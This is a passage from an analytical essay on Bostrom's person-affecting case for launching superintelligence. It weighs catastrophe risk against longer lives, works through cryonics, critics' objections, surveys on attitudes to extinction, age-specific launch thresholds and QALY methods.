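Slow trials would also delay the benefits of superintelligence, but this alone does little to justify a later launch. If its treatments always took ten years to reach people, postponing the launch by a year would still postpone them by a year, and another year's worth of people would die before they arrived. In the example with 10% safety progress, the ten-year lag lowers the launch threshold only from 18.6% to 18.5%.

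The more important question is how much sooner superintelligence would deliver a cure than weaker AI would. If weaker AI would find the same cure five years later, and the trials took equally long, an immediate launch would save only the people who would die in those five years, about 310 million or just under 4% of the world's population. A launch with a risk much above 4% would then be expected to kill more people than it saved. If superintelligence could deliver a cure 50 years sooner, perhaps by predicting a drug's effects so well that most trials became unnecessary, a much higher risk might be worthwhile.

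One of Bostrom's readers called the choice between building superintelligence and having no hope of better technology a false dichotomy. He thought we could get very ambitious benefits from AI without building systems that are autonomous and good at everything. He did seriously worry that such tools would also spread the means of destruction, which perhaps only a superintelligence could contain. In biology, for example, an AI that is very good at designing medicines may also be good at designing pathogens. Still, a government could restrict who uses a specialised medical system without first working out how to control a superintelligence.

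Other readers thought humans should make themselves more intelligent and have smarter researchers work on both ageing and AI safety. This would probably take much longer, since any children born with enhanced intelligence would need decades to grow up and train, and many of today's older people would die before then.

### Preserving the brain

People who died during a long wait might not be lost for good if someone could preserve their brains. Cryonics organisations store bodies or heads at very low temperatures in the hope that future technology will revive them. Another method, chemical fixation, uses substances such as formaldehyde to hold brain tissue in place.

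For preservation to work, it has to begin before the brain decays and keep whatever physical structure holds a person's memories and character. The storage must then last for decades or longer. Finally, someone has to learn how to repair the brain, or to read its contents and recreate the person in another form, and must want to do so. If the person were recreated, people might disagree about whether the original person had survived.

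Nobody has revived a preserved person, so the case for cryonics rests on what future technology might do. Writers at Biostasis, who support cryonics, argue that a brain can stop working without losing the structure on which a person's identity depends. They also complain that legal and other obstacles make cryonics less likely to succeed. They imagine a country that forbids CPR until 15 minutes after death, where critics conclude that CPR doesn't work because all the patients have brain damage. This is a reasonable answer to people who judge cryonics only by badly preserved patients, but it doesn't establish that a well-preserved brain would keep enough information.

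One LessWrong reader found it ironic that Bostrom's argument becomes a good argument for cryonics if the probability of AI catastrophe is replaced with the probability that cryonics fails. If revival gave people 1,400 more years of life, a 3% chance of it would be worth 42 years on average, slightly more than the 40 that the average person has left. Failure would also kill nobody, since cryonics patients are already dead.

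Another reader thought it absurd to launch immediately at a 50% risk, with safety improving by 1% a year, if a later superintelligence could probably recover preserved minds. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, waiting is better than launching at once if more than about 54% of the people who die in the meantime would eventually be revived after a successful launch. The share revived depends on how many people choose preservation and how likely it is to work for them. With more realistic death rates, waiting would be better in this case even without preservation.

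Almost no one who dies today is cryonically preserved. Since Robert Ettinger made the first serious proposal for cryonics in the 1960s, organisations have preserved only hundreds of people, and thousands more plan to join them, while about 170,000 people die every day. Someone who has signed up and trusts the method may have good reason to favour a longer wait, but preservation does almost nothing yet to reduce the number of lives the world would lose by waiting.

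Bostrom thinks the main obstacles to cryonics are social. He sees at least a somewhat decent chance that the technology has been good enough for decades, yet hardly anyone uses it. He suggests that people are put off partly because they would wake up cut off from the society they knew. *On the unpopularity of cryonics* lists more immediate drawbacks, including ridicule, quarrels with a spouse, and disruption to the way families cope with a death.

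The same essay compares cryonics with radical neck surgery for advanced cancer, which, with the usual additional treatment, gives patients about a 5% chance of surviving more than five years. Most patients refuse it, which counts against the view that people would accept a 95% chance of death for a chance at a longer life. But the surgery is also disfiguring, and the years it offers are far fewer and probably worse than those Bostrom has in mind.

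Preservation also works better alongside a delayed launch than as a replacement for superintelligence. If reviving people requires superintelligence, preserved people will stay in storage until someone builds it. An AI catastrophe would destroy their chances along with everyone else's, but they would no longer be aging, so they would lose very little from a long delay.

People who waited for AI would still depend on a functioning civilisation to look after them. Bostrom points out that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a global breakdown of order could be devastating for people alive today even if humanity later recovered, and the chance of such a disaster accumulates with every year of waiting. If we could somehow become safe individually and collectively, he writes, our own interests would favour developing AI much more slowly and cautiously.

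## The objection that people want more than their own survival

Bostrom's models count how long a person's future lasts and how good it is. Several critics think this is the wrong measure even if we care only about people alive today. Many of those people have children or hope to, and many would like humanity to carry on after them. The critics argue that we have to include these wishes when we judge what is in people's interests.

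This objection doesn't depend on the impersonal view. A critic can agree that possible future people have no claims of their own and still think that a woman of forty-five would lose more in a catastrophe than her remaining forty years.

### What the models leave out

In his comment on Bostrom's forum post, Kulveit gave three examples of things people want that QALYs don't capture. They want their children to have happy lives, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand.

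Häggström similarly complains that the paper considers people's well-being but largely ignores their preferences, such as his own concern for future generations. He suggests asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects that they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. Häggström calls it paternalistic to reply that people are confused about what they really want, and he won't accept such paternalism when it means a 95% chance that everyone dies. He also demands informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence.

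He may be right about the average person, but the answer someone gives when a strange question baffles them is weak evidence of what they would choose after thinking it over.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected more harshly. He compared the paper's outlook to that of a man who doesn't care how many other people he kills to avoid dying, and called that man's goal "deeply sociopathic". The comparison is unfair to Bostrom, whose models give every living person the same weight. Habryka's better argument was that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

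The formula for acceptable risk supports his point. Suppose a medieval generation had an average of 30 years left, and an alchemist offered them an elixir with a 1-in-1,000 chance of giving everyone 1,400 years. If it didn't kill them, they could expect about 31.4 years, so they should have accepted a risk of extinction of up to 4.4%. If twenty generations in a row had taken a gamble with that much risk, there would be a 59% chance that humanity had died out, and only about a 1% chance that anyone had found a working elixir.

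A strict defender of the person-affecting view could reply that each generation made a fair bet, and that the people who never existed lost nothing. Even so, most of us are glad that our ancestors didn't live by this rule. The test suggests that something is missing from a rule that lets each generation risk the whole future for a chance to live longer. It doesn't establish that superintelligence is a bad bet, since superintelligence has far better prospects than alchemy.

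### Bostrom's defence

Bostrom answered that he wouldn't claim that the person-affecting stance is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view, like one faction in a "moral parliament" where different ethical theories share power. He wrote that if ethics is complicated, we may have to study its elements one at a time. He says a separate analysis of existential risk would cover people's wish for the world not to end, but admits he might never write it.

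This is a normal way to do philosophy, but Habryka complained that Bostrom states his main claims without the necessary conditions. For example, Bostrom calls surgery the appropriate analogy for developing superintelligence without adding that this holds only for people who care about nothing but the lives of those now living. Bostrom pointed out that his subtitle mentions "Existing People", and Habryka replied that existing people care about the future too. Habryka was right that the subtitle is not enough, because it shows whose interests Bostrom considers but not that he leaves some of those interests out. Kulveit expected people to cite the paper as vague support for faster AI development, and Bostrom agreed that this was plausible.

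Bostrom replied more directly to Kulveit's point about living in a world we understand, saying that superintelligence could explain things to us better or improve our minds, and that most people already don't know how their devices work. Another reader thought Bostrom underestimated how conservative people are. He wrote that many people, religious or not, would find such a transformed society repellent, perhaps almost as repellent as the end of humanity.

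In the launch-now-or-never model, we can represent that dislike as a lower quality of life after the launch. The dislike has to be very strong to reduce the acceptable risk by much. If each year in the new world were only a tenth as good as a year now, 1,400 of them would still be worth 140 ordinary years, and the acceptable risk would be 71%. The acceptable risk would reach zero only if a year in the new world were worth about ten days in this one.

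### Children, parents and friends

Bostrom discusses how much people care about living relatives and thinks the effects roughly cancel out. A grandmother might want to wait for a safer launch because her grandchildren have most of their lives ahead of them, while her grandchildren might want to hurry because they love her and she may die soon. He finds it just as unclear whether caring about friends favors waiting or hurrying, since old people have lost many of their friends and young people haven't yet met many of theirs.

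Concern within families may be less balanced than this. Many parents would die for their child, but would be horrified if the child offered to die for them. If the old care more about protecting the young than the young care about protecting them, families as a whole will tend to prefer waiting. Bostrom also finds a slight reason to wait under prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to people who are worse off. If old people are worse off because they have less time left, their wishes count for more, including their wishes for the mostly younger people they love.

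Love for other living people does little to lower the acceptable risk of launching now rather than never, because it only moves one person's answer towards another's. A grandmother with 10 years left could accept a risk of up to 99.3% for herself, while a granddaughter with 70 years left could accept up to 95%. The grandmother's love for the girl therefore gives her no reason to refuse a risk below 95%. This argument doesn't extend to her hopes for great-grandchildren, because the model doesn't include people who haven't been conceived yet.

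### The price of caring about the future

A reader rebuilt Bostrom's simplest timing model to test how much the results depend on leaving out future generations. In the example with a 20% starting risk and 10% safety progress, people who give up a tenth of their life expectancy for those generations can wait about 11 years instead of eight months, and still expect 1,008 years of life.

The longer wait lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%. It also means that about 24% of the people alive today die before the launch, instead of under 2%. In the other cases he tried, the same sacrifice postponed the launch by at least four years, so people never launched immediately. If they were willing to give up half their life expectancy, they postponed it by at least 28 years. (As he noted, this achieves nothing if safety isn't improving.)

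These figures use the model's inflated death rate. With a more realistic rate, the best wait in the 20% example is already about ten years without any sacrifice. Giving up a tenth of life expectancy would extend the wait to nearly thirty years, by which time the risk would be about 1%.

A tenth here is 112 years, almost three times as long as the average person now has left to live. Giving up those years lowers the risk of extinction by about 12 percentage points, which is worthwhile only for someone who values humanity's survival, apart from their own, at more than about 900 years of life.

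To see how much this valuation matters, let W be the number of extra years of life that a person would find exactly as valuable as humanity's survival. If humanity is sure to survive without a launch, then

acceptable risk = (V₁ − V₀) / (V₁ + W)

This is the same as the earlier formula in which extinction is k times as bad as everyone's separate deaths, but with the extra loss measured in years. With 40 years left before a launch and 1,400 after a successful one, the results are:

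| Value of humanity's survival (W) | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best wait in the 20% example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 97.1% | 8 months |
| 40 years | 94.4% | 11 months |
| 400 years | 75.6% | 2.8 years |
| 1,400 years | 48.6% | 7.1 years |
| 14,000 years | 8.8% | 28 years |

Someone who would give their life today to save humanity may have a W of only 40, because they would lose only 40 years of life. In this model, even this person should accept a 94% risk rather than never launch. The answer is cautious only if W is comparable to the centuries of life that superintelligence might bring, partly because the model counts the thousandth extra year as much as the first. If later years counted for less, a smaller W would be enough.

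But a high W is plausible. Many people might turn down 1,400 more years of life if accepting them meant the end of humanity. Anyone who would turn them down has a W above 1,400 and should refuse any risk above 49%.

### How much do people care?

Barnett thinks people's behaviour shows they care much more about themselves and their living relatives than about the distant future. Birth rates are falling worldwide, parents don't devote most of their income to remote descendants, and political arguments are mostly about the living. Climate change is a partial exception, but he points out that emissions have kept rising through decades of debate.

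Low birth rates are poor evidence on this question. A couple with one child may care intensely about the world that child will live in, and people who want no children may still want other people to have them. The evidence from saving is also weak because, as one of Barnett's critics pointed out, people don't expect their savings to affect whether humanity survives, so they have little reason to save for that purpose however much they care. The critic thought people would predictably vote against accepting a higher chance of extinction in exchange for a few extra years of life, but he had no evidence for this.

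Governments can do more about humanity's survival than households can. Habryka noted that governments plan climate policy decades ahead and try to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom answered that they still act more as if only present citizens count than as if all possible future people count equally. They spend much less on these long-term problems than on amenities for people alive now, and often leave later generations with large debts.

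Habryka agreed that governments don't weigh everyone equally, but said that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive stays happy until they die. He was confident that almost any politician would call worldwide infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone then lived out a happy life. Bostrom's comparison with all possible people doesn't rebut this, because governments can fall far short of that standard and still have a W well above zero, the value his models use.

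Barnett also cited an experiment in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), which asked members of the public to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying, or between 80% and everyone dying. Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans chose the second. Barnett quoted the researchers' conclusion that people asked in this plain way do not find extinction "uniquely bad".

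Schubert and colleagues' other results support Barnett less. When they reminded people that survivors could recover and have a long future, the share choosing the second difference rose to 50% in Britain and 39% in the United States. When they described that future as better than today in every way, it rose to 77% and 67%. Right after the passage Barnett quoted, they warn that the answers people gave without these prompts may not be their considered views, because people often fail to think about the long term. The version with the better future fits this debate best, since the main reason to launch superintelligence is the hope of such a future.

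In another version nobody died, but 80% or 100% of people became sterile. 47% of British participants and 29% of American participants found the second difference greater. The question resembles Habryka's example of an infertile world, but it doesn't quite test his claim, because people could consider universal infertility catastrophic and still choose the first difference.

Even the plain answers don't imply that W is zero. If 80% of people each lose 40 years, the average loss is 32 years. Killing the other 20% adds 8 years plus W, so the second difference is greater only if W is above 24. A participant with a W of 20 would therefore have sided with the majority. Someone with a W of 25 would have given the same minority answer as someone with a W of a million, yet should accept a risk of about 95% in the launch-now-or-never model.

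*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) surveyed small online samples in the United States and China. Between 66% and 70% said extinction within the next century would be bad, and most of the rest thought it neither good nor bad. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, our duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. The first two concern more than a person's own lifespan, which supports Kulveit's point that people want more than QALYs.

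The strength of the concern is harder to judge. In one American sample, 63% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's highest priority, and the median participant wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on doing so. But when Coleman and colleagues asked another American sample to rank eight goals, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Most people seem to have a W above zero, but none of these surveys asked them to weigh humanity's survival against centuries of extra life for themselves.

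### The certain death of 97%

Even a small W matters when we compare a risk to everyone with the certain death of some. The reader who tested the 10% sacrifice also proposed the plan to kill 97% of people for certain and give the others 1,400 years. In the launch-now-or-never model, this plan is exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies, because either way a randomly chosen person has a 3% chance of the long life.

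The two are very different for humanity, though, because the gamble has a 97% chance of killing everyone, while the certain killing leaves about 240 million people, who could have children and rebuild. Anyone with a W above zero therefore has a reason to prefer the killing. The reader thought the killing was obviously horrible and concluded that the gamble, being worse, is horrible too.

Bostrom's reply about deliberate killing and inequality exposes a gap in this argument, though it doesn't restore the case for the gamble. The reader had suggested choosing the survivors at random, in groups large enough to keep families and friends together. Bostrom answered that this would give people equal chances but still leave their lives unequal. The gamble is worse for humanity's future, while the killing is worse for equality and requires someone to pick the victims. If we find the killing horrible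 because it is unequal and someone has to pick the victims, we can't assume that the gamble is just as bad.

The comparison is still useful at lower risks. Under the simplest timing model, launching at a 32% risk is the best choice in one case, and that risk is equivalent to the certain death of about 2.6 billion people. Someone who would reject that many certain deaths only because they are unfairly distributed could consistently accept the gamble. But anyone who thinks longer lives don't justify 2.6 billion deaths has the same reason to reject the gamble, and a further reason if they want humanity to continue.

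## How acceptable risk changes with age and health

The grandmother with 10 years left and the granddaughter with 70 could accept nearly the same risk for themselves, because any ordinary lifespan is short compared with 1,400 years. An American aged 20 has 59.7 years left on average, and one aged 80 has 9.4 (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026, *United States Life Tables, 2024*). If the only choice is to launch superintelligence now or never, the 20-year-old breaks even at a catastrophe probability of 95.7% and the 80-year-old at 99.3%.

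Time discounting widens the differences in acceptable risk between ages. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 undiscounted years, and a 20-year-old's ordinary remaining life is already worth 27. The acceptable risk falls to 17% at age 20 and 30% at 40, but is still 51% at 60 and 76% at 80.

When people can wait for a safer launch, age makes a large difference even without discounting.

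### Using a person's own chance of dying

Bostrom says that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. He doesn't calculate how much earlier. His timing model gives everyone the same mortality hazard of 2.5% a year, but we can replace it with a person's own current hazard, h:

p* = (h − m₁) / (h + r)

As before, m₁ is the hazard after a successful launch and r is the rate of safety progress, while p* is now that person's own launch threshold.

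The formula still works when the hazard rises with age. To decide whether to wait a little longer, she only needs to know her chance of dying during that time. Since her hazard rises while the risk of catastrophe falls, once launching becomes the better choice, it stays that way.

For example, an American aged 60 has a 0.8779% chance of dying within a year. As a continuous hazard, this is −ln(1 − 0.008779), or 0.00882. With 10% safety progress a year, the threshold is

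p* = (0.00882 − 0.00071) / (0.00882 + 0.10536) = 7.1%

The table below gives thresholds for other ages. They are new calculations that combine Bostrom's formula with death rates from Arias and colleagues. The last row is for a patient of any age with a life expectancy of one year and a constant death rate.

| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Threshold, 1% safety progress | Threshold, 10% progress | Threshold, 50% progress | Best wait from a 20% risk, 10% progress |
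|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.07% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 23 years |
| 40 | 0.22% | 12% | 1.4% | 0.2% | 15 years |
| 60 | 0.88% | 43% | 7.1% | 1.2% | 6 years |
| 80 | 4.6% | 81% | 30.5% | 6.3% | None |
| 90 | 13.8% | 93% | 58% | 18% | None |
| One year left | 63% | 99% | 90% | 59% | None |

If the risk of AI catastrophe is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the next year of work lowers it by two percentage points. Waiting that year is worthwhile for someone aged 40 or 60, who has less than a 1% chance of dying during it, but not for someone aged 80.

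The 20-year-old's threshold is zero because their chance of dying this year is already 1 in 1,400, the same as after a successful launch. They gain nothing by launching now instead of later, though they should still want a launch eventually because their risk of dying will rise with age. Women have even less reason to hurry, since an American woman's chance of dying within a year stays below 1 in 1,400 until she is about 30. In this model, a launch before then would slightly raise that chance.

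### Why the average misleads

Between ages 40 and 80, an American's remaining life expectancy falls from 41 years to 9.4, a factor of just over four, while the chance of dying within a year rises 21-fold. The choice between launching now and never depends on how remaining life expectancy compares with 1,400 years. The choice between launching now and later depends on how the annual chance of dying compares with the rate of safety progress, which is roughly the same size.

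Bostrom's average person has 40 years left to live, like an American of about 41, but the model assumes a constant 2.5% risk of dying each year, which is the rate for an American of 74. In effect, the model treats a middle-aged person as having as much reason to hurry as an old person. With 10% safety progress, it puts the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe at 18.6%, whereas someone who really is about 40 should wait until the risk is below 2%.

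If the risk of death rises with age, waiting can be worthwhile even when safety isn't improving. With the risk of catastrophe fixed at 80%, people in Bostrom's model should launch immediately. When the risk of death rises with age, however, a 40-year-old does slightly better to launch at 49, because she can live through some fairly safe years first and take the gamble when she has less to lose. Waiting adds only about two years to an average of 280.

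Age is also only a proxy for the risk of dying, which varies a lot among people of the same age. With 10% safety progress, the threshold at age 60 is 8.8% for American men and 5.4% for American women. Differences between ethnic groups are larger. Between 40 and 45, American Indians and Alaska Natives die at nearly nine times the rate of Asian Americans, which gives a threshold of about 5.7% for the first group and 0.1% for the second.

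### Slower progress and a smaller prize

Faster safety progress lowers the threshold at every age, but proportionally more for younger people. An 80-year-old's threshold is about seven times a 40-year-old's when safety improves by 1% a year, and about thirty times when it improves by 50%.

Slow safety progress still causes the larger disagreement between old and young over when to launch, because the young then have to wait much longer for a risk they would accept. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% of its level each year, an 80-year-old should want to launch at once, while a 40-year-old should want to wait nearly 20 years. By then, more than nine in ten of today's 80-year-olds would be dead. If the risk falls by 50% a year instead, the 40-year-old should hold out for a much lower risk, but the wait is short.

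The gain might also be much smaller than 1,400 years. In Bostrom's more modest case, superintelligence adds only 20 years to the average life. Age then matters even when the choice is now or never, because 20 more years is a much bigger gain for someone with nine years left than for someone with 60. If everyone gets 20 extra years, the acceptable risk is 25% at age 20, 33% at 40, 46% at 60 and 68% at 80.

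When people can wait, the threshold for this smaller prize is

p* = 20h / (1 + 20h + r × (L + 20))

where L is the person's remaining life expectancy without a launch. With 10% safety progress, this comes to about 0.6% at 40, 3% at 60 and 19% at 80. These figures are roughly half the ones for a prize of 1,400 years, so even a large mistake about the prize changes a person's threshold less than ageing by 20 years does.

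### Illness and poor quality of life

An illness that raises someone's chance of dying has the same effect as extra years of age. If a 60-year-old has a disease that doubles her hazard, her threshold with 10% safety progress rises from 7% to 14%, which is about the threshold of an average 70-year-old. A patient with 5 years left and a hazard of 20% a year should launch at any risk up to 65%, and the limit rises to 90% for a patient with one year left.

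These figures assume that the risk of dying is spread evenly over time. Some illnesses are unlikely to kill a patient for many months, and then become almost certain to kill her. Such a patient could wait at first with little risk of dying, even if her life expectancy is short.

Many people have illnesses that make life worse without making it much shorter. With quality weights q₀ and q₁ for life before and after the launch, and a discount rate ρ, the threshold becomes

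p* = (h + ρ − (m₁ + ρ) × q₀/q₁) / (h + ρ + r)

Suppose superintelligence would cure a 40-year-old whose chronic pain makes her years half as good as healthy ones. Without discounting, her threshold for acceptable risk is 1.7%, only slightly above the 1.4% for a healthy person her age, because a few more years of pain are a small loss next to the centuries of good health she would be risking. With 3% discounting, which favours an earlier launch when life afterwards would be much better, her threshold is 12%, while the healthy person's is 1.1%.

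With 3% discounting, the same pain raises an 80-year-old's threshold from 25% to 34%. The gap between old and young is much smaller among people whose present lives are bad, provided they are impatient. Poverty narrows the gap in the same way. If a launch would make a poor 40-year-old's life ten times as good, her threshold at 3% discounting is 21%, close to that of a healthy person in her late seventies.

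Bostrom also says that people with high discount rates should want an earlier launch. This is true of the woman in pain but not of the healthy 40-year-old, who would accept less risk when she discounts the future.

### If the treatment comes late or only stops ageing

In all these calculations, everyone has the death rate of a 20-year-old from the day of the launch, however old or frail they are. This assumption is most doubtful for the old and frail, who seem to have the most to gain.

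If the treatment takes five years to arrive, about 26% of today's 80-year-olds would die before receiving it, compared with about 5% of 60-year-olds. This delay makes a launch worth less to an 80-year-old, but she should still accept a risk of up to 99% if the alternative is never launching.

The delay also makes her more impatient. If people launch a year from now instead of today, she gets the treatment at 86 instead of 85, and her chance of dying during that extra year is 7.8%, compared with 4.6% for the coming year. With 10% safety progress, her threshold rises from 30.5% to about 43%, roughly that of an 85-year-old who would get the treatment immediately.

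If the treatment would take long enough to arrive, the very ill should instead accept less risk. The patient expected to live one more year has less than a 1% chance of living another five. If she were certain to die before the treatment arrived, a launch would add no years to her life, and she should refuse any risk unless the launch improved the short time she had left. The same is true of old people if the treatment doesn't work on severely aged bodies.

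A treatment might also stop ageing without reversing it. Everyone would then keep the death rate they had when treated. A 40-year-old would live another 456 years on average, a 60-year-old 113, and an 80-year-old only 21. If the choice were between now and never, the acceptable risk would be 91% at 40, 79% at 60 and 56% at 80, so it would fall with age instead of rising.

The young would also lose their main reason to wait. If the 40-year-old delays the launch by a year, the treatment will stop her ageing at 41, and she can expect 431 years from it instead of 456. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, she loses about 21 years on average by delaying and gains only about 10 from safer AI and the year she lives through while waiting. With 10% safety progress, the threshold would be between about 35% and 43% at ages 40, 60 and 80.

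This is a larger change than any of the others, and it shows how much young people's willingness to wait depends on full rejuvenation. They are willing to wait because they expect superintelligence to reverse any ageing that happens in the meantime. If it could only stop ageing at first but could reverse it a few decades later, most young people would live to see the reversal, and they would again have most of their reasons to wait.

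### People who have worked out their own odds

In 2022 a 23-year-old man in Britain calculated his own risk of dying from AI by combining a forecast of when AGI would arrive with an estimate that it would carry a 7.9% chance of catastrophe. He concluded that he had a 3.7% chance of dying from AI within 30 years and a 5.3% chance of dying from anything else. The comparison probably overstates the danger from AI because, as one reader pointed out, the 7.9% included outcomes in which humanity lost control but survived. Another reader objected to comparing death rates based on actual deaths with guesses about something that has never happened.

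A more detailed attempt followed in 2023, by an American born in 2001 who wrote under a pseudonym. This writer simulated many possible futures, using American death rates, forecasts that put AGI at around 2034, and a fairly pessimistic estimate of the chance of surviving it. If humanity survived, there was an 80% chance that it would eventually solve ageing, after five years on average. The results were:

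| Outcome for someone born in 2001 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Dies before AGI arrives | 10% |
| Dies from AGI | 35% |
| Survives AGI, but nobody ever solves ageing | 11% |
| Survives AGI, but dies before ageing is solved | 1% |
| Lives to see ageing solved | 43% |

For anyone born after about 1970, the two most likely outcomes were dying from AGI and living to see ageing solved. These results depend heavily on pessimistic assumptions. When the writer instead assumed that AGI would come around 2056 and that its risk would fall from 15% in 2023 to 1% by 2060, most people's chance of dying from it dropped to between 1% and 4%. A critic thought the five-year estimate for solving ageing was almost certainly false, because experiments on ageing have to wait for people to age.

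In an appendix, the writer warned readers not to conclude that they should speed up AI, and argued that safety work and healthy living were much better choices, even for most purely selfish people. Speeding up AI made sense only for someone extremely selfish and likely to die before AGI arrived.

The simulation's numbers support this for the young. Someone born in 2001 has a 90% chance of living until AGI and a 55% chance of both living until then and surviving it, which implies a risk of about 39% when it arrives. If AGI arrived immediately, nobody would die waiting for it, but this person would be better off only if the risk was below 45%, so skipping a decade or more of safety work would have to add less than about six percentage points to the risk.

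Later in 2023, another writer openly defended the trade that the appendix warned against. He wanted the world to balance caution and recklessness so that AGI would arrive as late as possible while he and the people close to him were still alive. He had never heard anyone else say this, but suspected that many people privately agreed and kept quiet because it sounded sociopathic. He also saw that it would set age groups against one another, since people with less time left would want AGI sooner.

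A person who knew when he would die would do best to launch AI the week before, because the risk of catastrophe would keep falling and he would lose nothing by waiting until then. People who don't know the date could easily die before AI arrives if they wait, so they have to launch earlier and accept a higher risk. The acceptable level of risk therefore depends on the chance of dying in a given period.

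Another forum writer imagined a 55-year-old choosing between AGI today, at a 50% risk, and AGI in 70 years, at a 1% risk. He thought AGI today might be the better choice for her, selfishly. If those are the only two dates, it is, because she would be dead long before the second. But if the risk falls by the same proportion each year, from 50% to 1% over the 70 years, she does best to wait about 14 years, until it is around 23%. Waiting raises her average remaining life from 700 years to about 950, although she has a 13% chance of dying before the launch.

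Some people reject the whole calculation. Häggström, who at 58 has more reason to hurry than most people, finds the case for speeding up AI abhorrent. Bostrom warns that people's stated preferences may not follow their narrow self-interest, for example because they disagree about how dangerous AI is or hope for glory or profit from building it.

Even people who think in these terms can misjudge their own risk of dying. In one online debate about pausing AI, a person in their mid-twenties said they were so unlikely to die of natural causes in the next 20 years that slowing AI down was well worth it for them. Their opponent replied that an American man of 25 had a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, about equal to his own estimate of the chance that AI would kill him in that time. At the latest death rates, the chance is 4.4% for men and 2.2% for women.

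The younger debater was surprised, but suspected that many of those deaths were of people who were already ill. An AI research tool later estimated the debater's own chance of dying within 20 years at 1.5% to 3%. Average death rates include sick people, so a healthy person's threshold should be lower than the one for their age in the table.

With 1,400 years of life at stake, a 20-year pause would be worthwhile for an average man of 25 if it cut the risk of catastrophe by about three percentage points. The younger debater accepted that, from a selfish point of view, a pause might not be worth it if it only cut the risk from 2% to 1%. The opponent asked whether the younger debater had old relatives they cared about. An American man of 65 has a 54% chance of dying before 85, so the same pause would have to remove a risk of about 53% to be worthwhile for him.

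## How people choose when length of life is at stake

The 65-year-old's break-even risk is 53% only if he values a gamble on length of life at exactly the average amount of life it offers. Many people don't, and their attitude to such gambles affects every acceptable risk calculated so far. Health economists have some evidence about this attitude because they work out the weights for QALYs by asking people to trade time, health and the risk of death against one another.

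### Two ways of asking

Suppose a healthy man develops an illness at 50 that causes slight trouble with walking and everyday activities. He has 20 years left to live. The standard gamble offers him a treatment that will either cure him for all 20 years or kill him immediately. The interviewer varies the chance of a cure until taking the treatment and living with the illness seem equally good to him. If that happens at a 75% chance of a cure, a year with the illness has a QALY weight of 0.75. He would accept up to a 25% risk of death to be cured, so by the formula for acceptable risk, his present life is worth 75% of a healthy one.

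The time trade-off involves no risk. The man chooses between 20 years with the illness and a shorter life in full health, and the interviewer varies the length of the healthy life until the man has no preference. If that happens at 13.3 years, the weight is 13.3/20, or about 0.67.

These are the average answers of 97 students at a Rotterdam business school, reported in *QALYs without bias?* (Lipman, Brouwer and Attema, 2019). The experiment didn't work for two other students because they refused to give up any years. For two worse illnesses, the standard gamble again gave higher weights than the time trade-off (0.71 against 0.61 for one, and 0.52 against 0.39 for the other). Earlier studies had found the same kind of gap.

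A student probably wouldn't really take a one-in-four chance of dying to get rid of slight trouble with walking. The standard Dutch weight for that illness is 0.88, and 29 of the 97 students gave at least one illness a lower weight than a clearly worse one. Answers to these questions are a rough guide to what people want, even when the illness is easy to imagine and only a few years are involved.

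We can still use the gap between the two methods to estimate how people value time. In the standard gamble, the healthy life and the ill one last equally long, so the result doesn't depend on whether later years count for less than earlier ones. In the time trade-off, the man gives up the last 6.7 of his 20 years. If he cares less about those years, he will give them up more easily, and the economist will overestimate how bad his illness is for him. If x years of life are worth x^α, the correct weight is (13.3/20)^α instead of 13.3/20. This matches the 0.75 from the standard gamble when α is about 0.70. The same calculation for the other two illnesses gives 0.69 and 0.70.

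The exponent α equals 1 − γ, where γ is the curvature parameter for risk aversion over life-years, so an α of 0.70 means a γ of 0.30.

### Estimates of the exponent

Bostrom reports that estimates of the exponent typically fall between 0.65 and 0.85, and he uses 0.74 (a γ of 0.26) as his middle value. An exponent of 0.65 makes 20 years worth about 1.6 times as much as 10, and an exponent of 0.85 makes them worth 1.8 times as much. Someone should then accept a risk of immediate death of up to 36% at the lower exponent, or 45% at the higher one, to double their remaining life. Both limits are consistent with Bostrom's doubt that many people would take this gamble at a 50% risk of death, but anyone who would also refuse at 30% is more cautious than any exponent in this range implies.

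He cites two studies. In the first, the economists Han Bleichrodt and José Luis Pinto (2005) estimated how the value of life depends on its length in several states of health, and found that each additional year adds less value than the one before. The second, *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models* by Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues, has the advantage of a large sample from the Spanish public. A journal published it in 2006 under another title.

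The researchers first used the time trade-off with 923 people to get weights for 43 states of health, each lasting ten years. They then asked another 296 people to compare two lives that differed only in the first year, which was followed in both by nine years of full health. They would spend that first year either entirely in a given state of health, or partly in full health and the rest in the worst state on the list.

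If every year counted the same, the first group's weights should have predicted how many healthy months the second group would ask for. The predictions were significantly wrong for 34 of the 41 states tested, by as much as 3.4 months. An exponent of 0.65 gave the best predictions and left significant errors for only nine states. Discounting time at a fixed rate did only slightly better than counting every year the same.

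Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues point out that their exponent can't measure risk aversion, because nobody in this study faced a gamble. It reflects some mixture of impatience and the declining value of additional years, which are difficult to separate. Bostrom's more cautious models discount future years at 3% and then apply an exponent to the result. If the exponent already includes people's impatience, those models count some of that impatience twice.

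### Losses and small probabilities

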